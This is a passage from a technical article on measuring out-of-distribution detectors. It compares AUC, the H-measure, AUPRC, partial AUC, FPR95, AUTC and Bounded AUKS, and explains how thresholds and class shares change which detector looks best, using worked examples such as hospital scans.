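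At π = 0.01, a detector that never raised an alarm would have a risk of 0.01, far below the 0.203 and 0.396 in the table. The reason to run a detector at such a low share must be that a miss costs much more than a false alarm. If it costs k times as much, the lower threshold is better when

kπ/(1 − π) > 0.4.

At π = 0.01 this requires k to be at least about 40. The OOD share and the cost ratio affect the choice of threshold only through their product, so a rare but serious error can have the same effect as a common, minor one. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) combines the two into a single quantity called skew, written here as z = kπ/(kπ + 1 − π). The lower threshold is better when z exceeds 2/7.

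For continuous scores, the best threshold is the score at which the expected loss from flagging an input equals the expected loss from accepting it. In the earlier example, ID scores are uniform on [0, 1] and OOD scores have density 2t. If false alarms and misses carry equal losses, the detector should flag an input when 2tπ > 1 − π, or t > (1 − π)/(2π). When half the inputs are OOD, the threshold is 0.5. When a third or fewer are OOD, no score is high enough, and the best policy is to flag nothing. The AUC is 2/3 in both cases.

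### Expected error at a random threshold

Some authors describe the AUC as a summary of performance over all thresholds. It can be converted into an average error rate, but the conversion requires π, the share of OOD inputs.

Suppose that the scores are continuous, and that someone sets the threshold by picking an arriving input at random and using its score. The threshold then comes from an OOD input with probability π and from an ID input with probability 1 − π. The next input to be judged is also OOD with probability π, which leaves four cases:

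- Both inputs are ID. This has probability (1 − π)², and the judged input scores above the threshold half the time, so the error rate is ½.
- Both are OOD. This has probability π², and again the error rate is ½.
- The threshold comes from an OOD input and the judged input is ID. The error is a false alarm, which occurs when the ID input scores higher, with probability 1 − AUC.
- The threshold comes from an ID input and the judged input is OOD. The error is a miss, and its probability is also 1 − AUC.

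The last two cases each have probability π(1 − π), so

expected error = ½[(1 − π)² + π²] + 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

Since (1 − π)² + π² equals 1 − 2π(1 − π), this simplifies to

expected error = ½ + π(1 − π)(1 − 2·AUC).

For an AUC of 0.90, the expected error is 0.30 when 50% of inputs are OOD, 0.428 when 10% are, and 0.492 when 1% are. At 1%, even a perfect detector has an expected error of 0.490, because nearly every randomly chosen threshold falls among the ID scores, where it flags half of the ID inputs on average.

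For any fixed π strictly between 0 and 1, a higher AUC means a lower expected error, so the AUC ranks detectors correctly by this criterion even when π is unknown. But the size of the reduction depends on π. Raising the AUC by 0.05 lowers the expected error by 0.025 at π = 0.5 and by 0.001 at π = 0.01.

A related formula applies when a clinic can check only a fixed share of its scans and starts with the highest scores. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, shows that if every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average TPR is π/2 + (1 − π)·AUC. With an AUC of 0.90, this is 0.70 at π = 0.5 but 0.896 at π = 0.01. The average is close to the AUC when OOD inputs are rare, because each OOD scan then has few other OOD scans ahead of it in the queue.

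### The H-measure and the choice of costs

A sensible user would weigh how bad each kind of error is and pick the threshold with the lowest risk, rather than pick one at random. The statistician David Hand asked what the AUC measures when users choose thresholds this way, and concluded that it is "fundamentally incoherent".

Let c be the cost of a miss as a fraction of the cost of a miss plus the cost of a false alarm, so that c = 0.5 means equal costs and c = 0.9 means that a miss costs nine times as much. With costs c and 1 − c, the best threshold T satisfies

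c·π·f_O(T) = (1 − c)(1 − π)·f_I(T).

Solving for c shows that it equals the probability that an input with score T is ID. Each cost fraction thus has its own best threshold and its own lowest possible loss. If c is uncertain, one can average the lowest loss over a distribution of likely values. Hand proved that the average becomes

L = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC)

if the best thresholds have the same distribution as the pooled scores. To see why, weight the loss at T by the pooled density π f_O(T) + (1 − π) f_I(T). By the equation for c, multiplying the pooled density by c leaves (1 − π) f_I(T), and multiplying it by 1 − c leaves π f_O(T). The weighted loss is therefore

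π(1 − π)[f_I(T)(1 − TPR(T)) + f_O(T)·FPR(T)],

and each of the two terms in brackets integrates to 1 − AUC.

Assuming that the best thresholds follow the distribution of the pooled scores amounts to assuming a distribution of costs, which changes from one detector to the next because the pooled scores do. For example, detectors A and B both have an AUC of 2/3. Detector A is the one above, with uniform ID scores and an OOD density of 2t, while detector B has uniform OOD scores and an ID density of 2(1 − t). If half of the inputs are OOD, the probability that an input is ID, given its score, ranges from 1/3 to 1 for A and from 0 to 2/3 for B. Reading the AUC as an average of lowest losses therefore gives no weight, for A, to cases where a miss costs less than half as much as a false alarm and, for B, to cases where it costs more than twice as much.

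These detectors aren't equally useful to someone who knows the loss from each type of error. If a miss has a loss of 2 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the best threshold for A is 0.25, which gives an average loss of 0.4375 per input. The best policy with B is to flag every input, which gives an average loss of 0.5. If the two losses are swapped, B has the lower average loss.

Hand compares the problem to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and then comparing the numbers. The proposed remedy is to fix the distribution of c for all detectors. By default it has the density 6c(1 − c), known as Beta(2,2), which peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at the extremes. If L is the average lowest loss under this density and L_max is the same average for a useless detector, then

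H = 1 − L/L_max.

H is 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one, and it can rank detectors differently from the AUC. Hand fitted two models to data on bank customers, the first using facts such as age and number of children and the second using housing and loan costs. The second model had a higher AUC than the first (0.591 versus 0.567) but a lower H (0.035 versus 0.038). Both models are poor and both gaps are small, so the example shows only that a reversal can happen with real data.

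The H-measure isn't prior-free. For the nine-input detector, it is 0.56 if half of the inputs are OOD and 0.50 if a tenth are. Hand considers this necessary because the loss from misclassification depends on how many inputs of each kind arrive. But H calculated at a benchmark's own ratio is as arbitrary as that ratio, so the user has to supply a realistic π. The default cost distribution is also a convention. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, replaced it with one that depends on the class priors, to suit unbalanced data.

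### A defence based on random thresholds

Flach and colleagues replied that the incoherence comes from assuming that users always find the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic, because a user may not know about ROC analysis, and the threshold that was best on validation data may not be best later. They suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen input, whatever the costs, and that every cost fraction c is equally likely, so the distribution of costs is the same for every detector. If the two costs are scaled to average 1, the expected loss then equals the expected error derived above.

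They also repeat the calculation with skew in place of the cost fraction. If every value of z is equally likely, the expected loss is

¼ + (1 − AUC)/2,

which doesn't contain π at all. Here π has disappeared because the average runs over every combination of frequency and cost, not because anyone has found out what π is. The loss ranges from ¼ for a perfect detector to ¾ for one that ranks every pair backwards.

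A finite test set gives nearly the same result. The nine-input detector has ten places to put a threshold, including above all the scores and below them. The mean of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, averaged over the ten places and both orders of the tied inputs, is 0.354. At a threshold of 0.4, the mean of the two rates is 0.2. The AUC is related to the average over all thresholds, but a hospital that tunes its threshold well would care about the value at the threshold it uses.

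Both results are correct, but they assume different ways of setting the threshold. Hand shows that the AUC isn't a common scale for the loss of detectors with well-tuned thresholds. Flach and colleagues show that it is one when thresholds are chosen at random, though few users would want to choose them that way. They also point out that the dispute doesn't affect the AUC's original meaning, the probability that an OOD input scores higher than an ID input, because that probability doesn't involve costs. Hand accepts that the AUC is also the average TPR when every FPR is equally likely, but argues that the problem determines the costs, whereas the user chooses the FPR.

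For users who do want to average over costs, Flach and colleagues recommend an older measure, the area under the cost curve. The cost curve plots the lowest achievable loss against skew, and the area under it treats all values of skew as equally likely. They show that H is a rescaled version of this area, except that it uses costs instead of skew, which is why it depends on π, and weights them by Beta(2,2). In a later paper, the same three researchers (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) advise more generally that users first decide how the threshold will be chosen, given what they will know at the time, and then compare detectors by their expected loss under that method.

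### AUC or AUPRC for rare OOD inputs

Many researchers hold that the AUPRC is the better measure when the positive class is rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to metrics, gives the usual reason. When there are many negatives, the FPR can be small even with a large number of false positives, so the AUC can look deceptively good.

AUC and average precision can give very different impressions of the same detector. Suppose the scores are normal with equal variance and the AUC is 0.95. Average precision is also about 0.95 if half of the inputs are OOD, but it drops to 0.40 if 1% are and to 0.32 if about 0.6% are. The AUC would badly mislead someone who expects most alarms to be genuine. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations from an international consortium on medical and biological imaging, accordingly lists class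 imbalance among the properties of a problem that researchers should record before they choose a measure.

When two detectors are tested on the same data, π is the same for both, so it doesn't make the AUPRC better for choosing between them. McDermott and colleagues show that the AUC and the AUPRC differ mainly in how much weight they give to each ranking error. They define a mistake as an OOD input that scores below an ID input, with no other score in between. Correcting any mistake raises the AUC by the same amount, 1/(mn), but it raises the AUPRC more if the two scores are high.

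For example, suppose a detector ranks ten inputs, from highest score to lowest, as

ID, OOD, OOD, ID, ID, ID, ID, OOD, ID, ID.

The AUC is 14/21, or 0.667, and the average precision is 0.514. Swapping either the top two inputs or the seventh and eighth raises the AUC to 0.714. The first swap raises the average precision to 0.681, but the second raises it only to 0.532. Which swap is more valuable depends on the application. If a laboratory can examine only the highest-scoring input, only the first swap matters. If missing an OOD input is dangerous and the threshold is therefore low, the second may matter more.

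The preference for high scores can also favour one group of inputs over another. If a detector serves two clinics with OOD shares of 5% and 1%, high scores will come mostly from the first clinic, so a developer who selects models by AUPRC will tend to choose improvements that help that clinic. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the scores are accurate probabilities in the group with the lower share, then as that share approaches zero, the mistake whose correction would raise AUPRC most is almost certainly in the other group.

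They simulated groups with these two shares and improved the rankings step by step, choosing each change by its effect on one of the measures. In one version, they tried 15 random reshufflings of neighbouring scores at each step and kept the best. Selecting by AUC improved both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved the group with the higher share and lowered the other group's AUC. Each group in this version had only 100 inputs, so a 1% share is about one positive input, and the size of the effect may not carry over to larger test sets.

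The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets and compared groups by sex and race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives. The bias of the AUPRC grew with the difference in shares (rank correlation 0.905), but this correlation comes from only eight comparisons.

They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim about rare positives. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The paper cited most often argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve. That is a different point, because a curve lets a user choose among many thresholds, while an area reduces them to one number.

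The AUPRC is still useful for some problems with rare positives. Su and colleagues show that, among detectors with the same AUC, average precision is higher for one whose top-ranked inputs contain a larger share of positives. Suppose 10% of inputs are OOD. One detector's top 7.7% of inputs are 80% OOD, while another's top 18% are 40% OOD, and both rank inputs randomly within the top group and within the rest. Both have an AUC of 0.80, but their average precisions are 0.57 and 0.34. A clinic with time to check only a few scans should choose the first detector. Positives are often rare where time for checking is limited, which may explain why the rule about rarity has seemed right to so many people.

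*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, selects its models by average precision, partly because a screening tool operates at the top of the ranked list. It also reports the AUC and notes that average precision isn't comparable between datasets with different shares of positives. The oesophageal cancer competition, by contrast, follows McDermott and colleagues in treating neither measure as generally preferable.

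Sampling error also affects the choice between the AUC and the AUPRC. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, simulated classifiers of slightly different quality and compared how well each measure could tell them apart, given its random variation. The AUC was generally better, but the AUPRC was better for choosing among classifiers that were already good and had to find rare positives. The simulations assume that improvement raises all positive scores by a constant, and a different kind of improvement could change the result.

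*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) considers applications that must keep the share of false detections below a limit. The AUC gives no control over this share. The AUPRC uses precision, but it measures the precision at a given TPR, whereas these applications need the highest TPR at a given precision. The paper therefore defines another area that averages the best TPR under such limits.

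### When an AUC carries over to a new OOD share

Using an AUC from a benchmark with 50% OOD inputs to predict performance in a clinic with 1% assumes that D_I and D_O are the same in both places. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, describe two situations in which this assumption is unreasonable. A class may contain subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or it may depend causally on some of the attributes the classifier uses.

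Fawcett and Flach accept both points but argue that the criticism goes too far, because in many applications the causation runs the other way. Their examples include a factory that coats fluorescent tubes using a heated vapour. As the heating elements age, they fail to reach the right temperature more often, which raises the share of defective tubes but doesn't change what the defects look like. The distribution of test readings within each class therefore stays fixed, and the ROC curve still applies. Similarly, an epidemic increases the number of infected patients without necessarily changing their symptoms.

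The opposite case arises when an attribute of the input defines what counts as OOD. Suppose a brain-scan classifier was trained on patients over 60, and the hospital treats every younger patient as OOD. The OOD share can't rise unless the patients' ages change, and D_O will probably change with them. The AUC may then change too, as it did with the mix of stroke and abdominal scans.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) applies the same distinction to medicine. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the symptoms, so a change in how common the disease is doesn't affect how well a test separates sick patients from healthy ones. It does change calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. In prognosis, patients' present characteristics cause the later outcome, so a change in the mix of patients affects how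 well a model separates them but not its calibration.

Knowing the direction of causation isn't enough if a class is a mixture. Fawcett and Flach give the example of mobile-phone fraud, where fraudsters and legitimate customers each include several types of user. If one type of fraudster becomes more active, the behaviour of fraudsters as a group changes even though no type behaves differently. The OOD class is especially prone to this because it contains everything the model wasn't trained on.

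If both distributions do stay fixed, a hospital can estimate π from the detector's own alarms, without checking which scans are OOD. The share of arriving inputs that a detector flags is π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, so

π = (share flagged − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

At a threshold of 0.4, the nine-input detector has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.4. If it flags 46% of arriving inputs, the estimate of π is 0.06/0.6, or 10%. If the OOD inputs then changed so that the true TPR fell to 0.8, but their share stayed the same, the detector would flag 44% of inputs and the estimate would fall to 6.7%. The hospital can't tell from the alarm rate alone whether OOD inputs have become rarer or harder to detect, so it still has to check a sample of its scans by hand.

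## What the area hides about any one threshold

A hospital needs the TPR and FPR at the threshold it uses to work out the detector's precision or to estimate π from its own alarms. A published AUC constrains these two rates, but often only loosely.

### What an AUC guarantees at one threshold

Take any threshold and compare random OOD–ID pairs. In a share TPR(1 − FPR) of them, the detector flags the OOD input and accepts the ID input, so the OOD input must score higher. In a share FPR(1 − TPR) it does the opposite, so the OOD input must score lower. In all other pairs the two inputs fall on the same side of the threshold, and either could have the higher score. Therefore

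TPR(1 − FPR) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − FPR(1 − TPR).

At a threshold of 0.5, the nine-input detector has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.4, so its AUC has to lie between 0.45 and 0.90. The actual value is 0.825.

Usually a reader knows the AUC and wants the TPR. Rearranging the upper bound gives

TPR ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/FPR.

An AUC of 0.99 therefore guarantees a TPR of at least 80% at an FPR of 5%, but guarantees nothing about the TPR at an FPR of 1%. In the worst case, 1% of the ordinary brain scans contain a metal artefact and score above every OOD scan, while the other 99% score below every OOD scan. The AUC is still 0.99, but a threshold between the scores of the artefact scans and the OOD scans gives an FPR of 1% and catches no OOD scans. Lowering the threshold just below the OOD scores would catch them all without adding false alarms, but a hospital that set the threshold from ordinary scans could not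 know that.

Real score distributions are rarely so awkward. The table compares the guarantee with the TPR for normally distributed scores of equal variance.

| AUC | Guaranteed TPR at 1% FPR | TPR for normal scores at 1% FPR | Guaranteed TPR at 5% FPR | TPR for normal scores at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 30% | 0 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 83% | 80% | 95% |
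| 0.999 | 90% | 98% | 98% | 99.7% |

An AUC of 0.90 is "excellent" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale. Yet even with well-behaved scores, a detector with that AUC misses 70% of OOD inputs when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of ID inputs.

### Crossing ROC curves

If one detector's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, it is at least as good at every FPR, and its area is at least as large. *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) warns that comparing areas can mislead when the curves cross. Narasimhan and Agarwal (2016), in *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, give a small example with two scoring functions, f₁ and f₂. In the language of detection, they rank four OOD and five ID inputs as follows:

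| Function | Inputs from highest score to lowest | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | OOD, ID, ID, OOD, OOD, OOD, ID, ID, ID | 0.70 |
| f₂ | OOD, OOD, ID, ID, ID, ID, OOD, OOD, ID | 0.60 |

With no false alarms, f₁ catches one OOD input and f₂ catches two. Allowing one false alarm changes neither count. With two false alarms, f₁ catches all four OOD inputs and f₂ still catches only two. So f₁'s larger area comes from FPRs of 0.4 and above, where few users would set a threshold. For anyone who can tolerate at most one false alarm in five ID inputs, f₂ is the better choice.

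### FPR95 and partial AUC

FPR95 replaces the area with a single point on the curve. In its usual form, which *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) sets out formally, the formula is

FPR95 = P(s(X_O) < t₉₅),

where t₉₅ is the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. This is 1 − TPR at an FPR of 5%, so by the bound above it can't exceed 20(1 − AUC). That limit only has any force when the AUC is above 0.95. In the example with crossing curves, FPR95 is 0.75 for f₁ and 0.50 for f₂, which reverses the order of the AUCs.

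On real data the two measures usually agree. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark for medical data in tables, found that methods with a high AUC mostly had a low FPR95. In one of the exceptions, the detectors RMDS and KLM had similar AUCs on the same network, but RMDS had a clearly lower FPR95.

Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) describe FPR95 as relying on "one arbitrary threshold" in their study of arc welding, *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*. The arbitrary choice is the 95%, which corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate. That rate may be far too high for a factory that inspects thousands of welds a day, and two detectors can rank differently at 5% than at 1%.

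Setting the threshold to catch a fixed share of OOD inputs is no less arbitrary, and it can do more damage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, used image classifiers to estimate how common each kind of plankton was in artificial samples of 500 images. With the maximum softmax probability as the detection score, thresholds that caught 95% of unknown organisms and debris badly distorted the estimates on all three datasets, mainly because the detector also rejected many familiar organisms. On two datasets, choosing the threshold that minimised the error in these estimates on validation samples worked better than choosing the one that accepted 95% of familiar organisms. On the third, the two thresholds were close.

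Partial AUC is a compromise between one point and the whole curve. It averages the TPR over a range of false-positive rates from u₁ to u₂:

pAUC(u₁, u₂) = 1/(u₂ − u₁) · ∫ TPR(u) du, with u running from u₁ to u₂,

where TPR(u) is the true-positive rate at an FPR of u. If the range starts at 0, this is the probability that a random OOD input outscores an ID input drawn from the highest-scoring share u₂ of ID inputs. *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025) defines the measure through such pairs. With 10,000 ID test inputs and a range of 0 to 1%, only the top 100 of them matter, so the estimate is less precise than the sample size suggests.

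A useless detector has a partial AUC of u₂/2 over a range from 0 to u₂, which makes raw values hard to read. The software package *pROC* therefore offers a rescaling by Donna McClish that gives 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the range:

½ [1 + (P − min)/(max − min)].

P is the area over the range before division by the range's width, and min and max are the values of P for a useless and a perfect detector. For a range from 0 to 0.2, min is 0.02 and max is 0.2. P is 0.05 for f₁ and 0.10 for f₂, so the rescaled values are 0.58 and 0.72.

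The user still has to choose the range, and that choice can determine which detector scores higher. With u₁ = 0, f₂ has the higher partial AUC if u₂ is below 0.6, the two tie at 0.6, and f₁ is higher beyond that. Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020) recount two medical cases in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*. McClish compared CT readings made with and without the patient's history and found a statistically significant difference at an FPR of exactly 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%. In a comparison of a computer with radiologists reading mammograms, the computer was significantly better over the part of the curve with a TPR of at least 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not over the whole curve (p = 0.21).

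A limit on the FPR alone may also include thresholds that catch too few positives to be useful. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) shows that this can lead to choosing the wrong classifier, and counts only the area where the FPR is low enough and the TPR is high enough. That requires two arbitrary limits instead of one. Carrington and colleagues object that partial AUC treats positives and negatives asymmetrically, so they average it with the corresponding area measured sideways, to the right of the curve. When the curve is divided into segments, the segments' averaged areas add up to the full AUC.

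### A perfect area and a narrow gap

If the AUC is 1, some threshold separates ID from OOD inputs without mistakes. But the AUC doesn't show how wide the gap between the ID and OOD scores is, or whether a user will choose a threshold inside it. Suppose ID scores are evenly spread from 0 to 0.50 and OOD scores from 0.51 to 1. A user who sets the threshold at 0.6 misses 18% of OOD inputs. If the ID scores had stayed below 0.1 and the OOD scores above 0.9, any threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, including 0.6, would have made no mistakes.

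Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated nine detectors to show what the standard measures miss. Three of them have an AUC of 100%, although their scores are separated to very different degrees. The paper proposes the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages both error rates over all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1:

AUTC = ½ [∫ FPR(t) dt + ∫ (1 − TPR(t)) dt], with t running from 0 to 1.

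Lower is better. For the three detectors with a perfect AUC, the AUTC is 5.17%, 42.72% and 29.47%.

The formula is simpler than it looks. An ID input with a score of 0.3 raises a false alarm at 30% of the thresholds on the scale, so the area under the FPR is just the mean ID score. Similarly, the area under the miss rate is 1 minus the mean OOD score. Hence

AUTC = ½ [1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score)].

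For the three simulated detectors, the mean ID and OOD scores must therefore differ by about 0.90, 0.15 and 0.41. But a large difference in means does not guarantee that the two sets of scores are fully separated. A detector that scores 95% of OOD inputs 1 and all other inputs, ID and OOD, 0 has an AUTC of 2.5%, better than any of the three, yet it misses 5% of OOD inputs at every useful threshold.

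Humblot-Renaux and colleagues concede that AUTC has a more basic weakness, since rescaling the scores changes it but leaves AUC the same. If a detector separates the two classes perfectly, a steep enough S-shaped function centred on the gap between their scores would bring its AUTC close to 0. Finding that function requires knowing where the gap is, which was the original problem.

Scores without natural limits, such as the energy, also must be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the lowest test score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, a single input can change the AUTC. With this scaling, the nine-input detector has an AUTC of 0.32. Raising its highest OOD score from 0.9 to 9 makes that input easier to detect, but worsens the AUTC to 0.37 because it squeezes the other scores together. The AUC remains 0.825.

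### Bounded AUKS

A more recent proposal considers only thresholds that someone might plausibly choose. Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, start from the difference TPR − FPR, which is the vertical distance of the ROC curve above the diagonal. (The initials stand for "area under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov curve", after a statistic that uses the largest such difference.) They average it over a range of thresholds:

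Bounded AUKS = 1/(t₂ − t₁) · ∫ [TPR(t) − FPR(t)] dt, with t running from t₁ to t₂.

Both ends of the range are calculated from the scores of normal inputs, which correspond to ID inputs. The lower end t₁ is the median normal score plus twice the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of those scores from their median. The upper end t₂ is the score that about 1% of normal inputs should exceed. Because extreme scores are scarce, Zhang and Du estimate t₂ by fitting a standard model of distribution tails to the highest tenth of the normal scores.

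They compared ten detectors on photographs of manufactured goods from MVTec AD and VisA. The task was to find the defective pixels, so the AUC here is computed over pixels rather than whole images. The table shows six of the ten, with ranks in brackets.

| Detector | AUC, MVTec AD | Bounded AUKS, MVTec AD | AUC, VisA | Bounded AUKS, VisA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 0.9845 (1) | 0.8329 (1) | 0.9885 (1) | 0.8718 (1) |
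| PatchCore | 0.9801 (2) | 0.7964 (2) | 0.9804 (4) | 0.8036 (4) |
| FastFlow | 0.9738 (4) | 0.7574 (7) | 0.9705 (6) | 0.7820 (8) |
| SuperSimpleNet | 0.9645 (6) | 0.7673 (6) | 0.9604 (9) | 0.8004 (5) |
| EfficientAD-M | 0.9579 (8) | 0.7708 (3) | 0.9834 (3) | 0.8420 (3) |
| STFPM | 0.9473 (10) | 0.6345 (10) | 0.8843 (10) | 0.5433 (10) |

The detectors' AUCs on MVTec AD are within 0.04 of each other, while their Bounded AUKS scores span 0.20. The same detectors rank best and worst by both measures. Some of the changes in rank between them are less meaningful than they look, since the detectors ranked third to sixth by Bounded AUKS differ by only 0.0035.

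On pictures of cashews, EfficientAD-S, FastFlow and Reverse Distillation had almost equal AUCs of 0.9536, 0.9525 and 0.9514. FastFlow marked large areas of normal background as defective, while Reverse Distillation outlined the defects most cleanly. Reverse Distillation also had the highest Bounded AUKS, 0.7940, and FastFlow the lowest, 0.7014. This is suggestive, but Zhang and Du drew the outlines at each detector's best threshold, which they found using the labels. A more convincing test would set the thresholds in advance and check whether the detectors with a higher Bounded AUKS then made fewer errors.

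Zhang and Du also tried averaging over the whole scale from 0 to 1. SuperSimpleNet came first on both datasets, and they judged that the rankings agreed poorly with what the pictures showed. That result also counts against AUTC, because the full average is the difference between the two mean scores, which equals 1 − 2·AUTC, so both measures rank detectors in the same order.

Bounded AUKS is closely related to partial AUC. By Zhang and Du's own estimates, its thresholds cover false-positive rates (FPRs) from about 1% up to roughly 11% to 16% of normal pixels. They object to using ranges of FPR because they say calculating it requires labelled anomalies, but the FPR depends only on normal inputs, and they set their own upper threshold at an estimated FPR of 1%. Unlike partial AUC, bounded AUKS gives equal weight to equal steps in the score, so a non-linear rescaling can still change it. Zhang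 and Du also chose the multiplier of 2 and the 1% by hand, partly by looking at how many anomalies the detectors caught at different settings.

### One threshold for all OOD sources

Benchmarks usually test a detector against several OOD datasets separately. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that even measures computed at a single threshold may use a different threshold for each dataset, while a deployed detector needs one threshold for all of them.

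Suppose ID scans have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0, stroke scans have a mean of 1.5 and abdominal scans have a mean of 5, all with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is 0.86 for stroke scans and 0.9998 for abdominal scans.

| Threshold | ID scans flagged | Stroke scans missed | Abdominal scans missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 22.7% | 22.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1.64 | 5.0% | 55.8% | under 0.1% |
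| 2.50 | 0.6% | 84.1% | 0.6% |

An evaluator who optimizes the threshold for each dataset separately will use 0.75 for the stroke scans and 2.5 for the abdominal scans, and can report error rates of 22.7% and 0.6%. No single threshold achieves both rates, and at 2.5 the hospital would miss 84.1% of the strokes.

FPR95 has this problem only when OOD is the positive class. Catching 95% of the OOD scans then requires a threshold of about −0.14 for the stroke scans and about 3.36 for the abdominal scans. If the threshold is instead set to accept 95% of ID scans, it is 1.64 for both. The miss rates can then be compared directly at the same FPR, and they may differ widely. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues reported that ODIN, an early detector based on softmax probabilities, missed 4.3%, 11.4% and 50.9% of the inputs from three OOD datasets at an FPR of 5%.

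### Setting the threshold from ID data

Anyone who has trained a classifier has in-distribution (ID) data, so a threshold based on ID scores is the most practical choice. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that such a threshold can control the false-positive rate but not the miss rate.

A common way to set the threshold comes from conformal prediction, a set of techniques for attaching guarantees to a model's output. The detector scores N ID inputs that were not used in training, and α is the highest acceptable FPR. The threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest of these scores, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the detector flags anything above it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this rule to set an OOD threshold.

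With 99 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new ID input comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only five of those places are above the threshold. The FPR is therefore at most 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general guarantee. With fewer than 19 calibration inputs, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so a 5% guarantee is possible only by flagging nothing.

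The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital has only one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, split about 530,000 pictures of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they aimed for an FPR of 10% and measured the actual rate on the remaining pictures. The measured rates followed a beta distribution, as theory predicts. The standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points for sets of 10,000, 0.9 for sets of 1,000 and 3 for sets of 100.

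*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) specifies how many ID inputs are enough for the limit to hold, with high probability, for the particular calibration set used. Novello and colleagues instead raise the estimated FPR until there is 99% certainty that it is not too low at any threshold. With the corrected rates, most AUCs on OpenOOD fell by one or two percentage points. For example, the energy score's AUC on the harder CIFAR-10 tests fell from 86.93% to 85.90%.

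A detector can have a low FPR and still catch almost no OOD images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examined a simple score from a vision-language model at the threshold that accepted 95% of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images from standard OOD datasets also passed.

Adding OOD examples makes it possible to balance the two kinds of error. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) uses a measure that chooses the threshold on validation data to maximize a weighted average of accuracy on known classes and the rejection rate on unknown ones. *SmoothOperator* (2026) does not use this measure because the measure requires a substitute OOD set, often from a different dataset. Hahn and colleagues use the classifier's mistakes on validation data in place of OOD examples and choose the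 threshold with the largest TPR − FPR. However, the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones need not be the one that best separates ID from OOD inputs.

Miss rates can be far lower on familiar OOD data than on unfamiliar data. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) fitted detectors to known OOD datasets. In an ImageNet test, one of them missed 4.98% of OOD images from those datasets and 35.32% of images from an OOD dataset it hadn't seen. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its miss rate rose from 26.20% to 79.84%.

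The false-positive rate (FPR) can also miss its target if the calibration inputs differ from those in use. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) set thresholds for an FPR of 10% in 96 combinations of models and data. Thresholds based on the training data produced an average FPR of 19.4%, while those based on held-out ID test data produced 10.0%.

The threshold can be recalibrated on the inputs that arrive in use, but these are unlabelled and some will be OOD. Balachandran proves that this limits how many OOD inputs a rule can catch while controlling its FPR. Suppose 5% of arriving inputs are OOD and their scores look exactly like the top 10% of ID scores. Inputs with such scores then make up 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14.5% of arrivals. Without labels, the same scores could equally come from ID inputs alone, after a change in their distribution. To keep the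 FPR at 10% in that case, a rule can flag at most 10% of arrivals, so in the first case it catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the OOD inputs. Balachandran's own method for recalibrating without labels kept the average FPR at 4.2% and typically caught about two thirds as many OOD inputs as a threshold set using the labels.

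## What two score distributions leave out: correct answers and untested inputs

Computing an AUC requires two lists of scores, one from ID inputs and one from OOD inputs. Neither list includes whether the classifier's answers were right, and the OOD list covers only the inputs that someone chose to test. A hospital could pick the detector with the highest AUC and still get more wrong diagnoses than with another system, or fail to flag a kind of OOD scan that was not in the test set.

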